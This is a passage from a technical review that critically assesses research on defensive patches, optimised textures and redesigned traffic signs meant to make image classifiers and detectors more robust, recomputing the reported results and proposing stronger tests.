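The first stage makes a starting pattern for each category, without any photographs. The program puts a frame on a blank picture and adjusts it until a separate classifier, VGG-19, is confident that the frame alone shows, say, a ship. If $\delta_0$ is the frame and $k$ the category, it minimises

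$$L_p = -\log P_{\text{VGG-19}}(k \mid \delta_0)$$

In the second stage, the program tunes a separate copy of the frame for each of $N$ classifiers, using photographs and the ordinary classification loss. It then adjusts one shared frame to resemble the tuned copies, by minimising

$$L_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert G(x \oplus \delta) - G(x \oplus \delta_i) \right\rVert^2, \qquad G_{pq}(I) = \sum_c I_{pc}\, I_{qc}$$

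Here $x \oplus \delta$ is a photograph with the shared frame, and $\delta_i$ is the copy tuned for classifier $i$. $G$ is a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of pixels $p$ and $q$. Each entry is the product of the two pixels' values in a colour channel $c$, summed over all channels, so it is large when both pixels are bright in the same colours. Programs that repaint a photograph in the style of a painting use Gram matrices to record which features occur together. Wang and colleagues hope matching these matrices will preserve what the tuned copies have in common. The shared frame then becomes the starting point for the next round.

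The printed formula is puzzling because it compares raw pixel values rather than features inside a network. With only one classifier, the shared frame would minimise this loss by becoming identical to the tuned copy, so the matching step should make no difference, but it did help in the paper's tests. The released code may calculate the matrices differently, so anyone reproducing the method should check the code first.

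Those tests used patches made with ResNet-50 and scored them on corrupted photographs:

| | VGG-16 | ShuffleNet-V2 | MobileNet-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 27.99 | 32.37 | 27.31 |
| With Gram matching | 34.51 | 43.03 | 30.19 |
| With Gram matching and the starting pattern | 46.85 | 50.35 | 45.86 |
| No patch | 54.67 | 49.71 | 52.04 |

Wang and colleagues credit Gram matching with the improvement in transfer, and the starting pattern with resistance to corruption. But on two of the three unseen models, the starting pattern improved transfer more than the matching did. Using the starting pattern also means that a patch described as made for one model drew on two. The second, VGG-19, is closely related to VGG-16, but this can't explain all of the improvement, since the starting pattern helped MobileNet-V3 most.

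The paper also includes heat maps of the areas that influence a classifier's answer. These areas spread out when a patch is added, which Wang and colleagues interpret as greater use of global features. A classifier that recognised only the frame would also produce a wider map, because the frame runs around the outside of the object.

### Making one pattern for several models

The obvious approach for a designer with several models is to lower the average loss across all of them. As with the shared aids of Kim and colleagues, this gets harder with each added model, because every model has to classify the same pattern correctly.

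Wang and colleagues obtained their best results with four models. The defensive patches raised average accuracy on corrupted photographs from 52% to 84% and brought every classifier above 98% on uncorrupted ones. Average accuracy rose from 82% to 97% under the simulated laser and from 41% to 61% under the adversarial patch.

However, these results do not test transfer, because the method optimises the pattern on the same four classifiers used to score it. They do show that one pattern can work on several known models at once, which would be enough for a company that could obtain every model the pattern had to work on. A test of transfer would optimise the pattern on three of the classifiers and score it on the fourth.

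In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, Wang and colleagues report that they made patches with one to four models, and that patches made with more models did better on unseen models. They refer readers to the supplement for details, but the file posted as the supplement is an anonymous copy of the submitted paper and does not contain the figures.

The standard method did badly even on the four models it was optimised for. It lowered MobileNet-V3's accuracy on corrupted photographs to 36%, from about 50% without a patch. Wang and colleagues blame the averaging, which they think ignores what the models have in common. But a simple way of combining two models worked well for detectors, so the standard method may just have needed different settings here.

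#### Detectors

Si and colleagues first tried patches made with a single detector. Patches made for Faster R-CNN did not work well on SSD, and vice versa. The researchers then tried both kinds on three unseen detectors: FCOS, RetinaNet and YOLOv5. The Faster R-CNN patches consistently helped all three find slightly more objects in corrupted pictures, but the SSD patches did much worse. Si and colleagues concluded that transfer from a single model is difficult.

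Si and colleagues optimised each patch on two detectors, alternating between a signed gradient step that lowers Faster R-CNN's loss and one that lowers SSD's. The finished patches helped both detectors. They also report large improvements on FCOS, RetinaNet and YOLOv5, which they had not used in the optimisation. They measured both recall and precision for detections with confidence above 0.5, so a detector could not do well on both by reporting the object everywhere.

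This is the best evidence that a helpful pattern can transfer. Its main weakness is that the results appear only as bar charts, so the size of the gains is hard to compare with other work. The detectors may also be more similar than they appear. FCOS and RetinaNet came from the software library torchvision, where the usual versions of both, and of Faster R-CNN, extract features with a ResNet-50. The usual SSD uses VGG-16. If Si and colleagues used these versions, that could explain why Faster R-CNN patches transferred better than SSD patches. YOLOv5 has a different design, so the gain there is more persuasive.

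Researchers who study attacks already have a larger test of this kind. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) optimised a set of attack patches on a group of models, pasted them into ImageNet photographs at random positions and angles, and measured their effect on 15 models outside the group. The same procedure would work for helpful patches, and publishing the patches would let others test them on new models.

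### Textures for a whole car

Pestana and colleagues claim that their textures transfer well to other classifiers. They tested one computer model of a car, rendered from three viewpoints with different lighting. They optimised textures separately for VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, then scored each texture on all four. Of the three kinds of texture, one covered the whole car and two left out areas such as the windows and tyres. One of those two was made with 10 light optimisation steps and the other with 50 stronger ones.

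The results table gives a classifier's confidence for each view it got right and a cross for each one it got wrong. The totals below count the correct views. Inception-v3 has its own column because it was the only classifier that recognised the unaltered car at all.

| Texture | On its own model | On VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, when unseen | On Inception-v3, when unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
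| Unaltered car | – | 0 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Whole car | 12 of 12 | 13 of 27 | 4 of 9 |
| Partial, light optimisation | 12 of 12 | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 |
| Partial, strong optimisation | 12 of 12 | 3 of 27 | 0 of 9 |

The whole-car textures transferred to some extent. Three classifiers that never recognised the plain car recognised the textured one in nearly half of the views, although their confidence ranged from 0.09 to 0.74. Inception-v3 did slightly worse with these textures than without them. Most of the apparent success of the lightly optimised partial textures came from Inception-v3, which was already the best at recognising the plain car. The strongly optimised partial textures stopped it from recognising the car in any view.

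"Transfers well" is therefore too generous, and a test of one car in three views could not support such a general claim. The difference between the textures is more useful, and plausibly arises because models respond alike to the recognisable parts of the whole-car textures, such as the door handle, but differently to the noise in the strongly optimised partial ones. The number and strength of the optimisation steps also differed, so the test can't isolate the cause.

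All the textures worked perfectly on their own models, so a designer who checked only those models would have no reason to prefer one over another. It would be better to keep one model out of the optimisation, score the pattern on it every few steps, and stop when that score begins to fall. The final test would then need a second unseen model.

### Newer models

All the models in these cross-model tests are convolutional networks, which process an image with small filters that slide across it. Their designs date from about 2014 to 2020. Kim and colleagues tested each helpful change only on the model they had made it for. They called for large studies with more varied models, but nobody seems to have published one.

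There also seem to be no tests of helpful patterns on vision transformers, vision-language models or the models that control robots. Recent work on these systems concentrates on attack and defence. For example, *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a transferable attack on robot controllers that combine a vision network with a language model and output movements. The attacker optimises a single patch to disrupt the robot across different moments, viewpoints and scenes. A designer could reverse the objective to help the robot, but it is unknown whether the resulting patch would work on another robot's controller.

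Ordinary adversarial examples transfer poorly between convolutional networks and transformers. But attacks that aim for a chosen label transfer better, including to transformers, when the attacker makes them with a network that has had light adversarial training. A helpful pattern also aims for a chosen label, so optimising it on such a network might help it transfer too. This would be easy to test, since only the model used in the optimisation changes.

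### When a model is updated

No published test appears to check whether a pattern still works after the model it was made for is updated. The closest evidence comes incidentally from Salman and colleagues, who made textures with ResNet-50 and scored them in a simulator with ResNet-18. The textures still helped, but the two models are different sizes of the same design and were trained on the same photographs.

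An update that keeps the model's design and adds training data is probably a smaller change than a switch from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. If the maker replaces the design as well, losses like those in the CIFAR-10 table are possible. A factory that controls its robots can score its old stickers on the new model before installing it, and print new ones if necessary. A bus company doesn't control the software in cars and may not know when a carmaker changes it, so a livery that helped last year's cars could hinder this year's without anyone noticing. Carmakers could catch the problem by including patterned buses in their pre-release tests, provided the bus company had told them about the pattern.

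## Tests in simulated scenes and with printed patterns

Pasting a patch into a photograph doesn't test whether it still works when printed, mounted on a curved panel or lit by low winter sun. To check its livery, a bus company can put the design on a computer model of a bus and test it in a simulator, or print it and photograph the result. Researchers have tried both methods. The simulations cover thousands of views and the printed trials far fewer, and the bad weather was either artificial or of unclear origin.

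### Objects in a simulated city

Salman and colleagues used AirSim, a Microsoft simulator that runs inside a video-game engine and reproduces effects such as soft shadows. They downloaded one 3D model each of a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a trailer truck, and compared each model's ordinary surface with an optimised texture. They placed each object at five locations in a simulated city and photographed it at each location from a grid of 1,000 camera positions, always pointing the camera at the object. This produced 5,000 pictures of each version of an object in each kind of weather.

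The textures had to cope with several changes at once. Salman and colleagues had made them with ResNet-50 and a different renderer, but tested them with ResNet-18 and the game engine's own streets and lighting. The simulator also generated the bad weather inside the scene, whereas ImageNet-C adds it to a finished picture. (The main text of the paper lists snow and fog, but the appendix lists dust and fog.)

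The optimised warplane, minibus and truck did better than the ordinary ones in every condition. But charts in Salman and colleagues' blog post about the work show that the ordinary ship did slightly better in light fog and dust, and the optimised ship did better only as conditions got worse. The paper's captions describe the optimised objects as consistently better, which is not quite right for the ship. The accuracies appear only as bars, so the size of the gains is hard to state.

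The ordinary warplane was black and grey, and visibility in the simulator was poor, so any lighter paint might have helped. Salman and colleagues checked this by testing a white warplane, which did even worse than the dark one. This control is useful, but it doesn't rule out that any bold, multicoloured pattern would have worked.

The test provides less evidence than the large number of pictures suggests, because neighbouring camera positions give nearly identical views. It is informative about viewing angle and distance, but every minibus picture shows the same minibus, so it provides little evidence about whether the method works on other buses. The camera also always pointed straight at its target, while a passing car may record a bus at the edge of the frame, blurred by motion.

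### Landing a simulated drone

The drone test measures what happens when a machine acts on the model's output. A camera under the drone photographs the pad, a modified ResNet-18 estimates the pad's horizontal position relative to the drone, and a controller converts the estimate into a velocity command. The drone moves, takes another picture and repeats the process. If $e(t)$ is the estimated offset at time $t$, the command is

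$$v(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt} + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau$$

The first term moves the drone faster when the pad seems further away, the second responds to how fast the offset is changing, and the third responds to errors that persist. Salman and colleagues tuned the constants by hand to 5, 5 and 0, so the third term had no effect.

In this loop, a consistent error does more harm than a random one. The drone stops moving sideways when the estimated offset reaches zero, so if fog shifts every estimate half a metre to the left, the drone will settle half a metre to the left of the pad. No choice of constants can correct this. Errors that vary from one picture to the next partly cancel out. A good landing pad therefore has to remove consistent errors above all.

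Salman and colleagues give these shares of correct landings:

| Weather | Ordinary pad | Optimised pad |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 60% | 100% |
| Denser fog | 0% | Over 70% |

These are the largest gains in any of the simulations, and the task matters to drone operators. The post doesn't give the number of landing attempts, but a difference between none and over 70% is unlikely to be luck unless there were very few.

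The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from optimisation. The ordinary pad was grey and white, much like fog, and the optimised pad had bright swirls of colour. Salman and colleagues don't report testing a bright yellow pad for comparison. They trained the position model on simulated pictures from a collection of 20,000, taken from random points in a cone above the pad, and don't mention fog in their description of these pictures. Retraining the model on foggy pictures, instead of changing the pad, might also have led to more successful landings.

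The experiment also ran entirely in one simulator, which supplied both the training pictures and the test flights. A real pad gets wet, dirty and scuffed, and rotor wash can blow dust across it.

### Patches optimised on rendered objects

Pestana and colleagues compared patches made from flat photographs with patches made by rendering the object itself. They tested both on computer models of an airliner, a traffic sign, a car, an aircraft carrier and a tram, each in three views with different lighting.

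The DenseNet-121 classifier recognised the object in 7 of the 15 views without a patch, in the same 7 with patches made from flat photographs, and in all 15 with patches made from renders. In the 7 views it recognised without a patch, its confidence rose by an average of 0.04 with the patches made from flat photographs and 0.27 with those made from renders.

Pestana and colleagues conclude that a patch has to be optimised in three dimensions to work well on a real object. The test favours that conclusion, because they made the successful patches with the same objects, renderer and classifier that they used for scoring, while the other patches came from photographs of other vehicles. A fairer comparison would score both kinds on a second car that wasn't used to make either, or on printed copies. Pestana and colleagues state that patches made from flat pictures work less well once printed,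 but they report no results of their own from printed patches.

### Printed patches on household objects

Salman and colleagues tested printed patches, made using flat pictures, on a toy racing car, a toy warplane, a coffee pot and an eggnog carton. They printed the patch for each object on a household inkjet printer and fixed it to the top of the object with clear tape. They then photographed each object with a mobile phone in 18 poses, once with the patch and once without, and gave the pictures to a ResNet-18.

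Each percentage in the paper corresponds to a whole number of photographs out of 18. The last column below gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gains that fit the data. The calculation assumes that the two sets of photographs are independent.

| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
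| Racing car | 4 of 18 (22%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 61 | 29 to 78 |
| Eggnog carton | 4 of 18 (22%) | 8 of 18 (44%) | 22 | −8 to 48 |
| Coffee pot | 7 of 18 (39%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 17 | −15 to 44 |
| Warplane | 12 of 18 (67%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 17 | −12 to 42 |

Only the racing car's gain is clear. Its accuracy could plausibly be from 9 to 45% without the patch and from 61 to 94% with it, so the ranges don't overlap. For the warplane, the ranges are 44 to 84% without the patch and 61 to 94% with it, so a patch that had no effect, or was even slightly harmful, could easily have produced that result.

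Because Salman and colleagues photographed each pose both with and without the patch, a stricter test can count only the poses where the outcome differed. If the patch had no effect, the classifier would be equally likely to be right with it or without it in each of these poses. The paper doesn't give the results pose by pose, but the totals limit what they could be. For the racing car, the patch must have corrected at least 11 poses. If it spoiled none, the probability of a result at least this lopsided is about 0.1%. In the least favourable case, it corrected 14 and spoiled 3, and the probability is still only 1.3%. For the warplane, the most favourable case is three corrected and none spoiled, which has a probability of 25%.

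All four objects improved, and the total number of photographs recognised correctly rose from 27 to 48 out of 72. But the racing car accounts for 11 of the 21 additional recognitions. For the other three objects combined, the same calculation gives between 0.2% and about 14%, depending on how the poses pair up. These results suggest that printed patches can work and that one worked very well, but the typical benefit is unknown.

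The published figures are also inconsistent. A photograph caption in the paper gives the car 27% without a patch. The blog post gives it 46% without a patch and 96% with one, and gives the warplane 78% with a patch. No count out of 18 rounds to 27%, 46% or 96%, so those figures may come from a different set of photographs. In both versions, the patch greatly improves the car's result.

ImageNet has separate categories for racing cars and sports cars, so some of the errors on the plain toy may have been confusions between types of car. If so, part of the gain comes from identifying the type correctly, which matters less on a road than detecting that a car is there.

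These trials are good evidence that a pattern can still work when it is printed cheaply and photographed with a phone in ordinary light. None were run in bad weather, and none included a plain sticker or a patch photographed by itself for comparison.

### Printed borders on traffic signs

Wang and colleagues ran a larger trial on three real signs from a campus: a 20 speed limit, a no-entry sign and a "straight or left" sign. They used a colour laser printer and photographed each sign from the front, left and right at 0.5, 0.75 and 1 metre. This gave nine photographs for each combination of sign, condition and patch, or 324 in all. They again compared standard patches with their own defensive ones, which frame the sign. A ResNet classified the photographs.

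Each cell below gives the number of correct answers out of nine with no patch, the standard patch and the defensive patch, in that order.

| Sign | Ordinary conditions | Snow | Altered brightness | Attacker's sticker on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 speed limit | 4, 3, 5 | 4, 3, 5 | 3, 1, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| No entry | 8, 7, 9 | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 8, 9 | 4, 3, 6 |
| Straight or left | 4, 4, 5 | 3, 1, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 7 |
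| All three (of 27) | 16, 14, 19 | 14, 12, 20 | 13, 12, 19 | 8, 8, 17 |

The classifier did worse with the standard patch than with no patch in six of the twelve combinations, the same in three and better in three. In total, it got 51 of 108 photographs right without a patch and 46 with the standard one. Most of the differences within combinations are a single photograph, so this isn't good evidence that the patch does harm. It is better evidence that the patch didn't help much, since the 95% interval for its overall effect on accuracy runs from a loss of 18 percentage points to a gain of 9.

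This result is disappointing because the standard patches had worked on a ResNet-50 when Wang and colleagues pasted them into corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. A patch made for that model alone raised its accuracy from 52% to 79%, and one made for four models raised it to 63%. The printed test used different objects and a different dataset, so printing may not be the cause, but a designer who had relied on the digital scores would have expected too much of the printed patches.

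The defensive patch did better than no patch in all twelve combinations, with 75 of 108 photographs recognised correctly. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 26.86 percentage points over the standard patch. The improvement over an unmarked sign, which is what a road authority would be replacing, is 22 points, with an interval of about 9 to 35 points if the photographs are treated as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the photographs show the same three signs from the same nine viewpoints.

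In ordinary conditions, the defensive patch led to just one more photograph of each sign being recognised correctly. Most of its benefit came in the other conditions, but the results in snow are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues say they chose conditions to "simulate" real-world disturbances, but they don't explain in the main text how they produced the snow, which could have been real, artificial or added by software.

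The short test distances are a more serious limitation for road use. A car must recognise a sign from tens of metres away, when a narrow printed border may cover only a few pixels. The classifier also failed on 11 of the 27 unmarked signs in ordinary conditions from a metre or less, which is far worse than a driver would do. With a better classifier, any patch would have had less room to improve the results.

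### Filmed objects in frost

Si and colleagues tested printed copies of their detector patches by filming cups, bottles, laptops and people in four settings each, with and without a patch, keeping the movements as similar as they could. The people sat, did jumping jacks and stood partly hidden, and the cups and bottles appeared at steep angles. Si and colleagues then counted the frames in which the detector drew a well-placed box with confidence above 0.5.

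They report an average improvement of 30%. The averages over the 16 combinations of object and setting show where it comes from:

| Detector | Clear, no patch | Clear, patch | Frost, no patch | Frost, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 96.9% | 97.3% | 26.6% | 55.8% |
| SSD | 81.2% | 87.9% | 14.5% | 44.2% |

The 30-point gains occurred only in frost, and software almost certainly added that frost to the footage. Si and colleagues never state this outright, but everywhere else they use "frost" to mean the artificial ImageNet-C effect, and they leave natural changes in conditions to future work. The percentages also support this reading. For cups in one setting, Faster R-CNN scored 5.3% and 42.1% with frost and 89.5% without it, which would be 1, 8 and 17 frames out of 19. Scoring each video twice, once as filmed and once with frost added, would produce these matching totals.

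Those fractions also suggest that some settings had about 20 usable frames, although Si and colleagues say they converted each video into about 100. Either way, consecutive frames of one cup are not independent, so the number of combinations, 16, is a better guide to the sample size than the number of frames. The frost result is strong by that measure, because Faster R-CNN improved in 15 of the 16 combinations and already scored 100% in the other, and SSD improved in all 16.

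The patches helped only modestly in the footage as filmed, which is the true physical test. Faster R-CNN found nearly everything without a patch, so it had little room to improve. SSD gained 6.7 points on average, mostly on bottles, where its score rose from 50.0% to 88.9% in one setting. A patch occasionally seemed to hurt detection. For example, Faster R-CNN's score for cups fell from 100% to 89.5%.

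The trial suggests that the printed pattern still helps when it is photographed and software then degrades the picture. Real frost is a harder test because it scatters light before the camera sets its focus and exposure, and it can also form on the patch. Si and colleagues had also used artificial frost to train these patches, so the trial doesn't cover conditions that the designer failed to predict.

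### What the trials cover

The trials have different gaps. The simulator covers weather, the toys cover printing and the film covers movement. Combining their results could still mislead, because a pattern might survive each of these alone and fail when they occur together. For example, fog weakens colours that the printer has already dulled, and a steep angle leaves fewer pixels to show them.

| Trial | Printed? | Light and camera | Viewpoints | Bad weather |
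|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects in AirSim | No | Simulated | 1,000 at each of five locations | Simulated |
| Drone landing | No | Simulated | From above | Simulated fog |
| Five rendered objects | No | Simulated, with varied lighting | Three | None |
| Household objects | Yes | Real | 18 poses | None |
| Traffic signs | Yes | Real | Three directions, up to 1 metre | Snow of unclear origin |
| Filmed objects | Yes | Real | Varied, with movement | Frost, almost certainly software |

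### How printed patches differ from pasted ones

Two 2026 papers examine the gap between digital and physical tests more closely. Both study attacks, so their success rates don't apply to helpful patterns, but the problems of printing and viewing angle are much the same.

Woo and Lee tried their car-hiding patches in different positions. In digital tests, strips placed on the ground around a car worked best. They cut the detector's confidence that an object was present by 86%, against 73% for a patch on the roof. With printed patches, the order reversed. In the street scene, filmed from about 40 metres up, confidence with a roof patch averaged 20 to 34% of its normal level, while with ground strips it was 43% for one car and 75% for another. (The paper's table of printed results cites earlier work by Du and colleagues from 2022, so these measurements may be older than the paper.)

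Woo and Lee suggest that the ground strips depend on precise alignment with the car, which small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb. A roof patch moves with the car. This is a reason to put a helpful pattern on the object itself and to compare positions after printing, since the ranking from digital tests may be wrong.

They also tested random, unoptimised patches digitally. One on the roof lowered the detector's average precision from 56% to 20%, so merely covering part of a car had a large effect. None of the printed trials of helpful patterns described above reports a comparison with an unoptimised sticker of the same size, so it is unclear how much the optimisation itself helped.

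In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) test an attack patch from many viewpoints without photographing each one. They photograph a real scene from many positions and convert the pictures into a cloud of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, so that a computer can draw the scene from new positions. They then fix the patch to the surface of the reconstructed object and move the virtual camera.

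To check the method, they printed the same patches and attached them to seven real objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 300 photographs per scene and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same camera position as each photograph. They also tried the usual shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it into the picture. The table gives the percentage of views in which the attack succeeded.

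| Distance and angle from head-on | Printed patch | Reconstructed scene | Flat patch pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| All views | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |
| Under 1 m, beyond 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1 to 3 m, beyond 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| 3 m or more, within 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |

The second row shows that tests with pasted patches can mislead. Close up and at a steep angle, the real patch almost never worked, while the pasted one seemed to work more than half the time. Yuan and Zhang say this is because pasting can preserve a front-on appearance that a real sticker loses. Steepness alone can't explain the result, because the printed patch did well at the same angles from slightly further away. Perhaps the objects photographed differed from row to row.

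Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between the reconstruction and reality, but that figure compares only the two overall averages, in which errors at different distances can cancel out. At 3 metres or more, the reconstruction overestimated success by 15 to 17 percentage points. Yuan and Zhang therefore rely on it mainly at short and medium range, which limits its use for designing buses or road signs. The reconstruction also leaves out weather, changes in lighting and flaws in printing.

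The reconstruction is still more useful than a single average because it maps the distances and angles at which a pattern works. In the tests, attacks usually worked best near the view the patch was made for and weakened as the camera moved away. Training on varied sizes, angles and perspectives considerably widened the range of views where they worked, while training only on blur, noise and compression barely widened it.

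### A better test of a helpful pattern

For a landing pad, a better test would begin with a reconstruction of the actual site. In it, the operator could compare the optimised pad with the ordinary one and with a third in a plain bright colour or an unoptimised pattern. The operator would need to score each pad across the whole cone of approach, using at least one model that was not used in the optimisation. This would show where the optimised pattern improves recognition and where it makes it worse. The operator would then print all three and photograph them from a sample of the same positions, to find out where the reconstruction can be trusted.

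Testing in real weather takes a long time but little new technology. A camera fixed above the site could record the pads for a whole foggy season while staff swap them in random order and an instrument logs the visibility. Swapping matters because fog can change within minutes, so an optimised pad and a plain one photographed an hour apart may have faced quite different conditions. The camera should also record the site with no pad, to count false alarms.

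The test also has to be large enough. An experimenter would need about 100 independent photographs with the patch and 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 67% to 83%, the gain reported for the toy warplane. Salman and colleagues had 18 of each. Photographing matched pairs could reduce the number needed. A hundred frames from one foggy morning would not be enough, because they share the same fog and so are not independent.

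## Tests of redesigned traffic signs under attack

Unlike fog, an attacker looks for the parts of a sign that the model relies on and covers them. In the earlier three-pixel example, the finished pattern of 1, −1 and 1 gives the correct class a probability of 0.65. If dirt turns a random pixel grey (a value of 0), the probability falls to about 0.52 on average. An attacker with a one-pixel sticker would choose the first pixel, which has the largest weight, and set it to −1. The probability then drops to 0.27, its level before the designer added any pattern.

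Traffic signs are an obvious target. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that cars can read signs only by camera, so other sensors such as lidar cannot correct a misreading, and that anyone can print a sticker. But defenders have an unusual advantage because a public standard fixes the design of every sign. An authority could redesign them all, and carmakers could train their models on the new designs before the signs went up.

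### Choosing the signs and the model together

Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, write this as a problem with three choices:

$$\min_{S,F}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim I(S)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(F(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the standard, a list of designs with one for each class of sign, and $F$ is the model. $I(S)$ is the set of all pictures that cameras would take of signs made to that standard. The attacker sees the signs and the model, then picks the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The designer picks the signs and the model to keep the loss low despite this change. Ordinary adversarial training solves the same problem with $S$ held fixed.

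The three-pixel example shows why it helps to choose the model as well as the pattern. With fixed weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, the designer cannot counter the one-pixel sticker, because the pattern is already at full strength. If the designer could spread the same total weight evenly, at about 0.53 per pixel, the undamaged sign would score the same, but the sticker would lower the probability to 0.39 instead of 0.27.

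Shua and colleagues redesigned seven European signs: no overtaking, no overtaking by lorries, no lorries, slippery road, road works, children and cyclists. They changed only the pictogram (the symbol inside the sign) and its colour, and kept the outer shapes because drivers rely on them (a triangle means a warning). A program inserted each design into photographs of signs on Austrian highways, then added effects such as blur, noise and darkness to produce 22,050 pictures. They did not test physical signs. The test pictures all came from four street scenes not used in training.

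The researchers chose the pictograms by greedy search, which settles one sign at a time and does not revisit earlier choices. For each sign, they found five alternative symbols online, such as different bicycle silhouettes, and trained five models on each alternative. They kept the symbol whose models had the highest average robust accuracy, the share of pictures still classified correctly after an attacker has altered them.

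The loss has a gradient with respect to a sign's colour but not its symbol, because symbols are separate drawings with nothing in between. The program trained the model briefly, attacked pictures of one sign, and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to that sign's colour. It then moved the red, green and blue values by 0.01 each in the direction that lowered the loss, and went on to the next sign. The model has to train alongside the colours, because a fully trained model is already most robust on the colours it was trained with.

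### Results for seven signs

Shua and colleagues designed separate signs to resist two kinds of attacker. The first can change every pixel value in the image file by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The second adds four square stickers of any colour, which together cover about 5% of the picture. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the original signs and then with the redesigned ones. All the models had adversarial training.

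| Attack | Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | ResNet-18 | 87.84 → 93.47 | 49.25 → 74.43 |
| Small pixel changes | MobileNet | 77.29 → 89.33 | 28.09 → 60.58 |
| Small pixel changes | VGG | 87.98 → 93.34 | 48.55 → 73.88 |
| Stickers | ResNet-18 | 95.81 → 97.11 | 67.53 → 83.86 |
| Stickers | MobileNet | 92.50 → 95.58 | 45.28 → 69.86 |

In every row, the redesign removed about half of the errors under attack. Accuracy without an attack also rose, which is unusual for a defence. The sticker test omits VGG because adversarial training failed on the original signs.

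Shua and colleagues ran the search separately for each of the three architectures, so their results show that the method works with different models, but not that a single set of signs would. A country needs one standard for every car, and they did not test this by training a VGG or MobileNet on the signs designed with ResNet-18. They did check whether the signs depend on one particular trained model, and found that they don't. New models trained from scratch on the finished signs came within about 3 percentage points of the original models against pixel changes, and within 1.66 points against stickers. A ResNet-18 trained with a different adversarial method also did better on the new signs, with robust accuracy of 69.26% compared with 52.67% on the old ones.

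A road authority also needs one set of signs that resists both attackers. Shua and colleagues leave that to future work, because defences against several kinds of attack at once have had limited success.

#### Whether the colours needed optimising

Colour helped more than the pictograms did. That is unsurprising if each sign ends up with its own colour, since a change of 8 brightness levels cannot turn a blue symbol red. This raises the question of whether any distinct colours would work.

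Shua and colleagues tested two simple alternatives to optimising the signs' colours. One gave each sign a random colour. The other randomly distributed among the signs the seven extreme colours a screen can show apart from white (black, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta). They chose these colours because the optimiser's colours had ended up close to them. With all seven signs recoloured, both alternatives had lower robust accuracy than the redesigned pictograms in their default black or black and red.

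So it seems to matter which sign gets which colour, perhaps because yellow and cyan symbols are hard to see on a white sign. But the comparison may still favour the optimiser. Shua and colleagues ran the colour search ten times and reported the model that did best on validation pictures. They don't mention doing the same with random assignments. There are 5,040 ways to assign seven colours to seven signs, and choosing the best of even ten would have made a fairer baseline.

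Colour coding is also easy with only seven signs. The German sign collection GTSRB has 43 classes, and a camera could not tell 43 colours apart at dusk. Shua and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small subset of signs and that the method is not ready for use on roads.

#### How hard the attackers tried

A weak attack can make any defence look effective. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends testing with adaptive attacks, which it defines as attacks that are built after the defence is complete and use knowledge of how it works.

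Shua and colleagues come close to this standard. Their attackers had full access to the final model, and the defence has no further step for an attacker to get round. They tested pixel changes with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For stickers, they compared several published methods. One did badly with its fixed sticker positions, and they combined it with another to make a stronger attack than any of the originals. They also ran a verification program on the ResNet for up to ten minutes per picture to look for successful attacks that AutoAttack had missed. The program found none, but it could not prove that any picture was safe.

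However, if the colour of the symbol identifies the sign, a vandal could lay tinted film over the symbol. This would change the sign more than the first kind of attack allows, and might cover more of it than the second allows. Pavlitska and colleagues also list attacks that use shadows, imitation raindrops and a translucent patch on the camera lens. Shua and colleagues tested none of these attacks.

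They did not print any signs or stickers, and argue that printing would only weaken the attacks, so real robust accuracy should be at least as high as they measured. This holds only if the new signs remain recognisable when printed. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) describes how the reflective foil on signs can make bright areas look larger and hide the small dark parts of a pictogram. Its simulated pictures left out this effect. Hingun (2023), in *REAP*, applied patches with realistic geometry and lighting to more than 14,000 photographed signs. Patch attacks seemed a smaller threat than people had believed, and an attack's success in simpler digital tests did not predict its success in this more realistic one. The sticker figures above could therefore overstate both the danger to ordinary signs and the benefit of new ones.

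#### Whether people can read the new signs

Signs redesigned for cars to recognise would make roads more dangerous if drivers could not read them. Shua and colleagues recruited 118 people online and excluded ten with unusually low scores, leaving 108. Each participant saw one of three sets of signs. They first saw a legend explaining the seven signs in their set, then labelled 14 degraded pictures by choosing from seven answers.

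People who saw the standard signs got 94% right on average, compared with 93% for the signs designed against stickers and 90% for those designed against pixel changes. The rise in errors from 6% to 10% was statistically significant. The rise from 6% to 7% was not (p = 0.11), but a study with roughly 36 people in each group could easily miss a small real difference.

The legend makes this an easy test, because people had seen the symbols explained a few minutes earlier and had no time limit or traffic to deal with. The test does not measure whether a driver who learned the old signs twenty years ago would understand a new one at 100 km/h. Shua and colleagues also don't say which signs the ten excluded people saw. If most of them saw the new ones, the exclusions would hide part of the problem. The study did not examine colour blindness either, though Shua and colleagues want future designs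 to take it into account. It matters a good deal when a design relies mostly on colour.

### Signs that a model can read from any fragment

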